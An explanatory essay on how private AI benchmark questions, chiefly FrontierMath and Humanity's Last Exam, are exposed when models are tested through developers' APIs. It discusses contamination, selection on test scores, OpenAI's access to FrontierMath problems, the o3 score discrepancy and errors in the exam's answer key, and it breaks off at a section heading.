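# Keeping private research-level test problems secret when AI models are tested through their developers' APIs

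## What a private test set protects, and what an API test reveals

A benchmark is a set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether a model's output matches the key, and the method of combining the results into one score. Many benchmarks make all four parts public. Some evaluators, the organisations that own or run a test, keep the questions and the key private because a model trained on them can score well without being able to solve anything new.

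One such test is FrontierMath, which the research organisation Epoch AI assembled with more than 60 mathematicians. Some of its problems take a specialist several days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 338 problems since a large correction on 12 June 2026, with 295 in the base set (Tiers 1–3) and 43 harder ones in Tier 4. Only twelve are public. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, covers many academic subjects besides mathematics. It has 2,500 public questions and a private set.

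The strongest AI models run only on their developers' servers. Outsiders use them through an API, an interface that sends text to those servers and returns the model's response. An evaluator therefore has to send its private questions to the developer to test the model, and the developer has an interest in a high score.

### Why evaluators keep questions back

Contamination is the use of test material in building a model, which makes the model's score overstate its ability on new problems. It can happen by accident, since developers train on text from across the internet, where published questions are widely copied. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), writing from the data-science competition platform Kaggle, report in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that every major language model they had tried showed detailed knowledge of Kaggle's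 standard test datasets. Truong and colleagues cite a starker case, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems are a small sample, but a general skill should not depend so heavily on when a problem was published.

*How far behind are open models*, a larger 2026 analysis covering 17 benchmarks, points to the same conclusion. It measures how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to reach scores that closed models reached first. The lag is now roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The analysts suspect that developers of open models fail to remove all the test questions from their training data, or train their models specifically to do well on the tests. But the public and private groups share no benchmarks, and all three "reasoning" benchmarks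 are private, so subject matter may explain some of the difference.

Humanity's Last Exam keeps some questions private to measure overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on the particular questions its developer worked with than on others like them. Scale AI gives contamination and "benchmark hacking" as its reasons for having private questions. If a model scores much higher on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, the gap is an estimate of how much its public score is inflated. FrontierMath keeps nearly all of its problems private. Both benchmarks depend on developers not having the private questions.

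A private set can also lose value without anyone training on it, through selection on the test, which means choosing among model versions or training methods by their test score. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a 40% chance of solving each of the 41 private problems in Tier 4, and announces only the best result. Chance alone spreads the scores with a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 41), about 7.7 percentage points, and the best of ten independent scores averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The announced score would be near 52%, although each version's expected score is 40%. On the 285 private problems of Tiers 1–3, the same procedure adds about 4.5 points. Real versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, which reduces the effect.

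Older evidence on this is reassuring. Sculley and colleagues recount studies of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark reused for years, and of Kaggle competitions with thousands of teams. In both, models' ranking on heavily used test data predicted their ranking on fresh data well. But the ranking can stay the same even if every model's score is inflated. The ImageNet researchers also trained their models on a fixed set of examples, whereas the developer of a language model can choose any training data.

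### Statement, answer, solution and grade

One of the public samples in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* illustrates the kind of statement and reference answer that could leak from a private test set. The statement asks how many quadruples of invertible 1000 × 1000 matrices obey certain multiplication rules, counting two quadruples as the same if a change of basis turns one into the other. The reference answer, which is the final answer used for grading, is 625243878951.

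The worked solution is the argument that leads from one to the other. The multiplication rules turn out to be those of S₅, the group of permutations of five objects, so each quadruple amounts to a 1000-dimensional representation of S₅, a way of writing the permutations as matrices. Every such representation is a sum of irreducible ones, the basic building blocks, and S₅ has seven of these, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The number of ways to make 1000 out of those seven is the coefficient of t¹⁰⁰⁰ in

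1 / [(1 − t)² (1 − t⁴)² (1 − t⁵)² (1 − t⁶)].

A developer that has only the problem statement must still solve the problem before it can train on an answer, either by paying mathematicians or by running a strong model many times. But the statement reveals the topic, so the developer could write practice problems about representations of S₅. The reference answer is useless without the statement. With both, the developer can use reinforcement learning, letting a model attempt the problem repeatedly and strengthening whatever led to the reference answer, 625243878951. Training on the worked solution teaches the model the method, which would also apply to 1001 × 1001 matrices.

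*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) calls its problems "guessproof", meaning that the chance of getting the right answer without doing the mathematics is below 1%. This protects against lucky guesses but not against memorisation, because a twelve-digit answer is short enough to memorise.

Even the grade on a single problem can reveal the reference answer, because a developer that has the submitted answer only needs to learn that it was correct.

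### A FrontierMath problem in an API test

Suppose the matrix problem were private. Epoch AI runs its own evaluations with Inspect, a software framework for testing models, and has published the prompt it uses for FrontierMath. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the same wording. The prompt begins with standing instructions and ends with the answer type (here an integer) and the full problem statement. The entire prompt goes to the developer's servers.

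The model then works in a loop. It reasons in words and may write a Python program, for example to expand the power series above. The program runs for at most 30 seconds, and its printed output goes back to the model as input. Once input and output together reach 660,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model must submit an answer in its next message. At 1,000,000 tokens the conversation ends, even if the model hasn't submitted one.

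To submit, the model passes a short Python function called answer() to a tool named submit_answer. The function takes no input and returns the result, in this case 625243878951. Epoch's script runs it and compares the result with the reference answer, and the model gets 1 point or 0. By then the developer's servers have received a good deal, though not everything:

| Item | On the developer's servers after the test? |
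|---|---|
| Statement and answer type | Yes, word for word in the prompt |
| The model's reasoning | Yes; it arises there, even if the API passes only part of it to the evaluator |
| Python programs and their output | Yes |
| Submitted answer | Yes |
| Reference answer and the author's worked solution | No |
| Grade on this problem | No, unless the evaluator publishes results problem by problem |
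| Total score | Yes, once the evaluator publishes it |

The table covers only the test itself. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has separate access to many of the problems and solutions. Exposure is the arrival of private test material on a developer's systems, whether or not anyone there uses it. How long the material stays there depends on the contract.

While the prompts are stored, they are easy to find. Epoch's instructions are public and identical for every problem, so anyone able to search a developer's stored prompts for the opening sentence could retrieve the whole private set at once, along with the model's attempts. A successful attempt contains a correct answer and probably a usable argument. The developer doesn't know which attempts succeeded, but it can estimate this. If several separate runs arrive at the same twelve-digit number, that number is probably right, although the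 runs could also share a mistake.

Some other procedures also expose the correct answers. Phan and colleagues use OpenAI's o3-mini to grade responses to Humanity's Last Exam, and their grading prompt contains the question, the response and the correct answer. An evaluator who grades private questions this way sends the correct answers to OpenAI too, even when testing another company's model.

Models can also be tested without an API. To compare several models that had no API at the time, Epoch AI entered the problems from its *FrontierMath Tier 4* into the developers' web apps and graded the results by hand. The models had web search, which Epoch allows because the problems are not online and it considers looking up papers legitimate. A model that searches for related papers may include phrases from the problem in its queries, which exposes them to the search provider as well as the developer.

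Epoch also entered Tier 4 problems by hand into the AI workspace for mathematical research that *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes. This exposed the problems to the developers' system, but the developers say they did not see the problems or look into the workspaces during the evaluation. Outsiders have to trust this statement, which covers only the evaluation period.

### Who has to trust whom

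Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict in set notation. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_M is the information that the owner may demand from the evaluator for the test. P_E and R_E are the corresponding sets for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. In an API test, the problem statement lies in P_E ∩ R_M, because the developer's servers need it to run the model on the problem. To keep the statement private, the evaluator would need the model's weights, which lie in P_M. An API test resolves this conflict in the developer's favour, since the evaluator must send its questions to the developer without receiving the weights.

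Some evaluators respond by withholding their best material. Bucknall and colleagues cite ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on a "semi-private" set. The fully held-out set never went through the API.

Sculley and colleagues propose a stricter rule of thumb, which counts a test as leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it "over the wire" to a model. They grant that many developers offer controls against logging or storing prompts, but an evaluator then has to trust the company not to change its policy and every researcher who touches the data to follow it without error. The rule makes sense as a precaution, but it goes beyond the evidence about what happens to test questions. The leaks in their case studies come from Kaggle competitions, through such things as file timestamps and badly shuffled data, and none come from prompts in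 a developer's logs. They also work for a platform whose competitions they recommend as the remedy. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* takes the milder view that companies could extract questions from their API logs but that this is "somewhat unlikely". The disagreement is about how companies behave, which outsiders seldom get to observe.

### Models that evaluators can run themselves

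Open-weight models avoid this conflict because the evaluator can copy the weights to its own machines and run the same loop there, disconnected from the network if it likes. The problem statement, the reasoning, the Python programs and the answer all stay on hardware the evaluator controls. Kaggle gets the same protection for some competitions by having entrants submit their models, which it runs on a system isolated from the network.

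Evaluators do not always take this option when they have it, since large models need expensive hardware. *How far behind are open models* reports that Epoch AI, the evaluation organisation METR and the makers of the WeirdML benchmark use third-party hosting companies for open models to keep their private data away from the developers. The text still leaves the evaluator, but it goes to the host instead of the developer. A small drawback is that hosts sometimes serve a subtly degraded version of a model, which would lower its score.

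Developers of closed models will not hand over weights that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and ordinary API tests don't use secure enclaves, hardware that could hide the problems from the developers. Evaluators have therefore sent private problems to these companies, and scores have risen. When Besiroglu and colleagues announced FrontierMath in November 2024, none of six leading models solved more than 2% of it. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* reported 23 correct answers on the 48 private problems then in Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added after the announcement. Greater mathematical ability would produce such a rise, but training on exposed problems or selection on the test could also produce some of it. Once an evaluator has sent out a private set, later gains on it don't by themselves show how much mathematical ability has improved.

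## Who holds FrontierMath's problems and solutions

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath and owns 300 of the problems. It received most of those with their solutions, so it did not need an API test to see them. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, readers and most of the mathematicians who had written the problems could not have known this.

### How the funding became public

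The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. Epoch AI explained in a January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that its contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company in public. Epoch asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI gave permission only shortly before it presented its o3 model in a livestream on 20 December. About seven hours before the livestream, Epoch posted a fifth version with a sentence that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not say that OpenAI also had the problems.

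In the presentation, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model, according to a chart that The Decoder reproduced. OpenAI had run the test itself on its own copy of the dataset.

The rest came out in January, after an Epoch contractor complained on the discussion site LessWrong that Epoch had withheld information from contributors, Fortune (2025) reported. According to the contractor, Epoch had told the mathematicians not to put problems into Overleaf or Colab, two online tools for writing and coding, or discuss them by email. They had also signed non-disclosure agreements. The Decoder reported in its account of the post that these covered only the secrecy of the problems, and that most of the more than 60 contributors believed only Epoch would use their work. Epoch was giving the problems to an AI developer while the contributors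 were keeping them off other companies' servers.

Some contributors had guessed that the project had an industry sponsor. One mathematician wrote afterwards that this had been evident "reading between the lines" from the start, and that OpenAI was the obvious candidate. He had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and in hindsight he thought staying was right. Others objected to the work itself as well as to the secrecy. They had thought FrontierMath was a way to warn the public about AI progress, and would not knowingly have helped a developer measure and improve its models.

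Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work," he added. But Epoch AI acknowledges that it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the project. It told some of them, without naming the company, but did not tell many others.

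Epoch took the money to cover costs. It had approached several possible funders, and OpenAI offered technical expertise as well as funding. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. In the same statement, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. Its later handling of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is consistent with that promise. Epoch discloses in the notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that xAI paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits, and that Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement.

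The January statement also set out the terms of the deal with OpenAI, which commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has access to their statements and solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it may not share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written consent. This makes OpenAI the only developer that can run most of FrontierMath in-house, as often as it likes. Its competitors receive only the statements, when Epoch tests their models.

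### What OpenAI could see of the holdout

Epoch's staff gave three incompatible accounts of the hold-out set within about a week. Besiroglu, in the reply that Fortune quoted, wrote of an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set that enables us to independently verify model capabilities", as though the set already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was "currently developing" it. He expected to test o3 "without them having any prior exposure to these problems". Epoch AI then wrote in its formal statement that it was "finalizing" a set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions.

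Besiroglu's "unseen" might have referred only to the solutions. That reading doesn't work for Glazer's version, because a company that has the text of a problem has been exposed to it. The formal statement is the most specific of the three and agrees with Epoch's later counts, so it is the most reliable. It also means that no finished holdout existed when OpenAI announced its 25%, so nobody could have checked the figure against one.

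In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called it an "obvious sham" to treat such a set as a holdout. He argued that if Epoch can find mathematicians to solve the problems, so can OpenAI, which could even pay the people who wrote them. He compared OpenAI to a rich student who gets the exam questions early, without the answers to a few of them, and has plenty of time to hire tutors.

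Romer is right that the arrangement makes this possible. Epoch's job postings offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, and even at many times that price, 50 solutions would cost OpenAI very little. Solving someone else's problem is harder than writing one, because the writer can start from a result they already have, but the extra work would take a specialist only days. Still, OpenAI would have to cheat deliberately, by picking out the 50 problems, commissioning solutions and keeping the mathematicians quiet, whereas a file of problems and solutions on a company's servers can end up in training data through carelessness.

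Stronger models have since made it easier to generate the missing answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solves 50% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, so repeated runs could now supply many of those answers. The answers would do little to raise that model's own score, since it can already solve the problems, but they could raise the score of a smaller or later model.

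Romer also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. Epoch tested the released model in April 2025 and published a score far below OpenAI's. But OpenAI already had the statements of the problems used, so this wasn't the test on unseen problems that Glazer had described.

A conflict-of-interest statement that Besiroglu and colleagues later added to their announcement describes how Epoch chose the 50 solutions it withheld from OpenAI. Epoch picked them "randomly" from the solutions added in a coming version of the dataset, whose date the statement leaves as a placeholder. Random choice stops either party from putting the easy problems in one group. If the wording is exact, however, Epoch drew the holdout only from the newer problems, and OpenAI has the solutions to all the older ones, including those on which it had tested o3. A difference in difficulty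 between the two batches could therefore look like an effect of OpenAI's access.

### The count of problems and solutions

The fullest count comes from Epoch AI's post on GPT-5.4, and refers to FrontierMath v1, the dataset before the corrections of June 2026:

| Part of FrontierMath v1 | Private problems | Statements OpenAI holds | Solutions OpenAI holds | Withheld from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
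| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 solutions |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 statements and their solutions |

OpenAI therefore holds 94% of the private statements and 78% of the solutions. The 53 withheld solutions are three more than the 50 Epoch announced in January 2025.

Epoch's documents do not define "solutions". The word could mean only the reference answers or also the worked arguments, and a reader asked Besiroglu in January 2025 which it meant. OpenAI must have had the reference answers, because it graded o3 itself. Glazer's remark that OpenAI "has the dataset" suggests that it had more than the answers but does not prove it.

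Epoch protected Tier 4, released in July 2025, better than the earlier tiers. It withheld both the statements and the solutions for 20 of the problems, as Glazer had wanted for the original holdout. Epoch reported the same split when it tested GPT-5 Pro and again in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, where it compared the scores on the two parts and saw "no evidence of over-fitting".

The statements of these 20 problems have nonetheless passed through OpenAI's servers at least twice, because Epoch tests models on all 48 problems and ran GPT-5 Pro through both OpenAI's web app and its API. OpenAI staff would have to retrieve these statements from stored prompts, whereas Epoch gave them the other 28 problems directly. Epoch's tests also sent problem statements to Google and xAI.

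Less information is public about v2 of the dataset. Epoch AI states only, in its notes on the new version, that OpenAI "has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark" and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch AI's main page for the project, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, has a one-sentence disclosure about OpenAI's support.

The old count gives a range for the new one. Epoch removed five problems from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. Unless Epoch has since handed over or withheld others, OpenAI holds between 232 and 237 of the solutions in Tiers 1–3, and between 21 and 28 of the Tier 4 problems. As few as 13 Tier 4 problems may remain withheld, which is too few to reveal any but a very large difference in scores. Epoch also corrected 135 problems, and OpenAI's copies of these are out of date unless Epoch sent it the corrections.

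### A verbal agreement not to train

Besiroglu wrote in his January reply that Epoch and OpenAI had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". He noted that OpenAI employees had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out".

Several people urged him to get the promise in writing. A contributor to the benchmark doubted that this would help much, because no outsider could check whether OpenAI was keeping it and people often train on data without noticing. The reply was that a written promise would at least make breaking it riskier, since a whistleblower could then expose a breach of contract. Both points seem sound, since a written promise would have deterred deliberate training but done little to prevent accidental training.

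The larger gap in the agreement concerns uses other than training. Critics named validation, the routine testing of a model during development, which could let a developer choose between models by their scores on the test. A company that has the problems can test dozens of small experimental models on them, as well as snapshots of a large model during training. If only Epoch had the problems, OpenAI would get one score for each model it submitted, too late to change much.

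OpenAI could also use FrontierMath's worked solutions, if it has them, to test a process reward model, which scores each step of another model's reasoning so that bad lines of argument can be dropped early. Such a scorer is hard to check on advanced mathematics, and the solutions would show whether it scores correct steps highly. OpenAI would be keeping the agreement because the problems would never enter training data, but the problems would still have helped to shape the model. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this.

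The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used FrontierMath for validation. Nat McAleese of OpenAI then denied that the company had used the dataset "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". This denial goes well beyond the verbal agreement, because guiding development includes validation. The contractor accepted that the rumour was wrong if the denial was true.

The timing supports McAleese's denial. The version of the dataset on which OpenAI tested o3 dates from 26 November 2024, 24 days before the presentation, and the version in Epoch's paper is only five weeks older. That left little time to steer the development of a large model. But neither this argument nor the denial, which names only o1 and o3, applies to later models. OpenAI has now had most of the problems for about two years and has built many models in that time. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath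 results*, an essay from early 2025, a contributor of FrontierMath problems thought it likely that OpenAI was at least indirectly "hill-climbing" on the benchmark, meaning that it made repeated small changes and kept those that raised the score. He offered no direct evidence.

Those who trusted OpenAI not to train on the problems mostly argued that doing so would hurt the company itself. Besiroglu wrote that "labs benefit greatly from having truly uncontaminated test sets", and McAleese made the same point. A company that trains on its own test can no longer tell whether its next model is better, and hard mathematics problems are expensive to replace. Glazer personally believed that OpenAI had not trained on the dataset and had no incentive to lie about its score. Romer disputed the claim about incentives. He argued that in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, a false claim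 only needs to hold up long enough to secure the lead, because customers have no alternative by the time it is discredited.

Romer's argument shows that OpenAI could have a motive, but not that it acted on it. Self-interest is a fairly convincing reason for OpenAI not to train on FrontierMath, but it is also a reason to use the problems for validation. An uncontaminated test is valuable to a developer largely because it can guide development, so a company that protects FrontierMath for this reason also has a strong reason to use it often. The contractor made much the same objection, asking what valuable uses such a dataset has that don't guide development.

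Some commenters thought the worry was exaggerated, since OpenAI could hold out problems from its own training data for validation or hire mathematicians to write new ones. That is a fair answer to the charge that Epoch sped up OpenAI's research. But it doesn't make FrontierMath scores easier to interpret, because selecting models by their FrontierMath scores inflates those scores even if other problems would have guided the research just as well.

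### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and measured about 10%, as BusinessGhana reported. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, but headlines had reported the 25%. The smaller o3-mini had already shown a similar gap. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported 32% for it with a Python tool, and Epoch measured 11%.

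Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's tests, offered three possible explanations for the difference in results. OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. It might have let the model compute for longer on each problem. Or the results might differ because OpenAI used a version of the dataset with 180 problems, while Epoch used the later private set of 290.

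If Epoch's 290 problems included all of the 180, the change of problems can explain at most nine or ten of the 15 points between the two scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 of the other problems, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or nearly 16%. The rest of the gap must have another cause.

Computing time is a plausible explanation. Glazer, commenting on the essay about o3-mini, wrote that OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than users could, and that the model often used the extra time to catch its own mistakes. Epoch AI also had a much tighter limit at the time of the o3 test. In November 2025 it raised its budget tenfold, to the present million tokens per problem, because models were exceeding it more and more often, so the earlier limit was about 100,000.

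The two tests also used somewhat different versions of o3. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and general usefulness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early o3 on its own puzzles, wrote that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. Together, these differences could plausibly produce a gap of 15 points. They also mean that the 25% score came from a system OpenAI never released to the public.

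OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the Tier 3 problems, the hardest in the set, which is close to its 32% overall. But Epoch found that a version of o3-mini did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. Memorised answers would produce a flat pattern like OpenAI's, because a harder problem doesn't have a harder number to remember. Longer reasoning could also produce it, if the extra time helped most on the harder problems. The essay suggests a third explanation, that many problems in every tier may have needed few ideas, because it is hard to make a problem creative when its answer is a single number.

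o3's low score of 10% in Epoch's test is evidence against wholesale memorisation. Recalling a stored answer takes very few tokens, so a tight token limit would hardly have hurt a model that had memorised the answers. If the released o3 had memorised all 180 problems from the November version, and Epoch's 290 included them, it would have scored at least 62%. The low score does not rule out a handful of leaked answers, or that the model was selected partly by its score on the test.

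## The private questions of Humanity's Last Exam

Before releasing Humanity's Last Exam, its organisers tested each question on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to check that it was hard enough. This sent the private questions to those companies, whereas OpenAI received FrontierMath's problems under a contract.

### How the organisers chose the questions

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors had to submit each question with its answer, a worked solution, and their name and affiliation. Phan and colleagues describe the selection in the latest version of their paper. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the organisers' account in *Nature*, includes scores for newer models.

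Before an author could submit a question, the organisers' system tried it on several models. Questions with images went to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Text-only questions went to those four and to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. A question that called for an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since the model might have guessed.

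The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees suggested improvements and chose about 6,000 candidates. The organisers and a group of trained reviewers approved the final questions from these candidates. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept others private.

The number of attempts is probably larger than the number of distinct questions, because authors could revise a question and try again. The organisers encouraged revisions, such as adding answer choices, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The developers may therefore have received several drafts of the same question.

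### What the developers received

The private questions went through the same selection as the public ones, so the text of each had already been on three developers' servers. OpenAI also received the answers, because the organisers used GPT-4o as an automatic judge to compare each model's response with the author's answer. This check did not use the worked solutions.

The stored responses would be less useful to a developer than those from a FrontierMath test, because a question got into Humanity's Last Exam only if the models failed it. Google and Anthropic would therefore have had the questions along with mostly wrong answers. They could have tried the questions again later with stronger models.

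A developer also couldn't tell from its logs which questions had ended up in the private set. Removing the 2,500 published ones would leave more than 10,000 others that had passed the filter. At most about 3,500 of these can be in the original private set, since the organisers had only 6,000 candidates in all. But a developer that wanted to cheat could train on all the remaining questions without identifying the private ones. As with FrontierMath, the identical instructions in every prompt would make the questions easy to find in the logs.

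Under Sculley and colleagues' strict rule, the original private set already counted as leaked before anyone took the exam, but exposure alone doesn't show that any developer used the questions.

Some people at AI companies knew the answers to individual questions anyway. Phan and colleagues list contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is a much smaller risk, since each contributor knows only a few questions. Reviewers could see more, because they chose submissions in their own field from a shared pool.

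The organisers also built a later private set. After the exam came out, they accepted late contributions and received thousands. Phan and colleagues write that the organisers reviewed each one by hand and kept the new questions for future evaluations. They don't say whether these questions went through the model check. If the late questions skipped it, this set was better protected than the original one, at least until the organisers first tested a model on it through an API.

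### The gap that nobody can calculate

The gap between a model's scores on the public and private questions measures overfitting only if the two sets come from the same source, are equally difficult and contain the same share of errors.

The original private set should match the public set in source and difficulty, because its questions passed the same models and reviewers, but that screening also exposed them. If the late questions skipped the model check, they are more secret but less comparable with the public set. Phan and colleagues call them "of similar difficulty and quality" to the initial dataset but give no scores as evidence.

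The gap also has to be larger than chance would produce. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25.3% ± 1.7 percentage points on the public questions, according to the *Nature* article. On a private set of 500 questions, the margin would be ± 3.8 points, and a gap of up to about 4 points could be due to chance. With 3,500 private questions, the maximum possible, that threshold would fall to just over 2 points. The organisers have described the private set's purpose in some detail but have not stated its size in either account of how they built it.

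Even a gap of zero could mean either that the developer trained on neither set or that it trained on both. Comparing developers could help. The models that filtered the questions came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, not from xAI or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. If models from the first three companies did unusually well on the private questions relative to their public scores, and models from the others did not, that would suggest that someone had used the prompts from the filter. The comparison would work only for companies that had not since received the private questions in a test.

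None of this is possible without private scores, and the main results table has no column for them in either version of the paper. The public scores rose from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 25.3% for GPT-5, but nobody outside the organisers can tell how much of that rise would carry over to unpublished questions. The organisers' table in *Nature* lists models released after the exam separately because their developers had access to the public questions.

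### Wrong answers in the key

The public questions contain many errors, partly because of how the organisers selected them. The filter keeps questions that models fail, and if the author's answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly appears to fail. The filter can therefore greatly increase the share of bad questions. If 5% of the 70,000 submission attempts had wrong answers and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or more than a quarter.

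Reviewers were poorly placed to catch errors, because the organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes and told reviewers they didn't have to check an answer if that would take more than five. Phan and colleagues later invited readers to report errors, and the organisers checked each report by hand.

The organisers also recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full. After two rounds of these checks and further corrections, the *Nature* article estimates that experts disagree with the published answer on 15.4% of the public questions. On a subset in biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The organisers argue that a single reviewer often misses something, such as a decades-old paper that settles the matter, and that some questions depend on laboratory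 experience that outsiders cannot look up.

In *HLE-Verified*, a larger audit, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several AI models then attempted each question eight times, and the auditors compared the results with the published answer. The auditors certified 668 questions without changes. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable, and a third group chose the final wording, which added 1,143 corrected questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

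A question marked "uncertain" may still be correct. The auditors tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could settle what was correct. They left most of the uncertain questions in engineering and the humanities unresolved because they had no clear way to check them.

One repair looks more like a choice between two readings than the correction of a mistake. The question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes the next words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asks how often the target accepts the proposals if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. The auditors changed this to 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had seen this rounding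 could reasonably prefer the original answer.

Many of the other repairs clearly affect scores. The table gives the accuracy of seven models on text-only questions, as measured by Zhai and colleagues in February 2026. "Repaired questions" includes only those whose statement or answer changed, because repairing the worked solution alone cannot affect the score.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, after repairs | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, after repairs |
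|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 (fast reasoning) | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The table can also be used to estimate what share of the questions had flaws that affected the score. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired questions and 10 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the repaired ones make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%. These shares are well above the organisers' 15.4%, although the two audits used different standards.

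The new answers warrant some caution because the auditors work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. They also used AI models to suggest repairs, so answers on which models agree may have been more likely to enter the new key, which would raise the models' scores. However, experts made the final decisions, and Alibaba's model gained about as much as its competitors. The repairs did not change the ranking of the seven models on the full set.

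### How errors distort the comparison

Suppose a share f of the questions in a set is flawed, and a model scores s on the sound questions and w on the flawed ones. Its total score is

(1 − f) × s + f × w.

If the model has trained on neither set and the questions are equally hard, s and w are the same for both. The public score then exceeds the private score by

(f_private − f_public) × (s − w).

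GPT-5.2 scored 14% on the flawed questions, which implies about 40% on the rest. Raising the share of flawed questions in the private set by ten percentage points would therefore lower its private score by about 2.6 points, even without contamination. If the private set had twice the public set's share of flawed questions, the gap between the public and private scores would be nearly 7 points.

Such a difference is quite likely, because readers could report errors only in the public questions. The organisers could check the private questions as thoroughly themselves, but they would have to show that they had done so before a gap in scores could count as evidence of overfitting.

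The repairs in *HLE-Verified* can mislead in a similar way. They raise scores on the public questions by 8 to 12 points, so a model would score about that much higher on the repaired public set than on an unrepaired private one, even if it had never seen either set.

But the errors can also be used to look for memorisation in the public scores. A model that has memorised the answer key will reproduce its wrong answers, which a model that solves the problems will usually disagree with. In February 2026, none of the seven models matched more than about 20% of the original answers on the repaired questions. A model that had memorised the whole key would have matched close to 100%, so the public scores at that time were not simply recall of the published key. The test is worse at detecting smaller amounts of contamination. A match also doesn't always mean that the model repeated an error, because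 in some of these questions only the problem statement was wrong.

### Current scores and the replacement set

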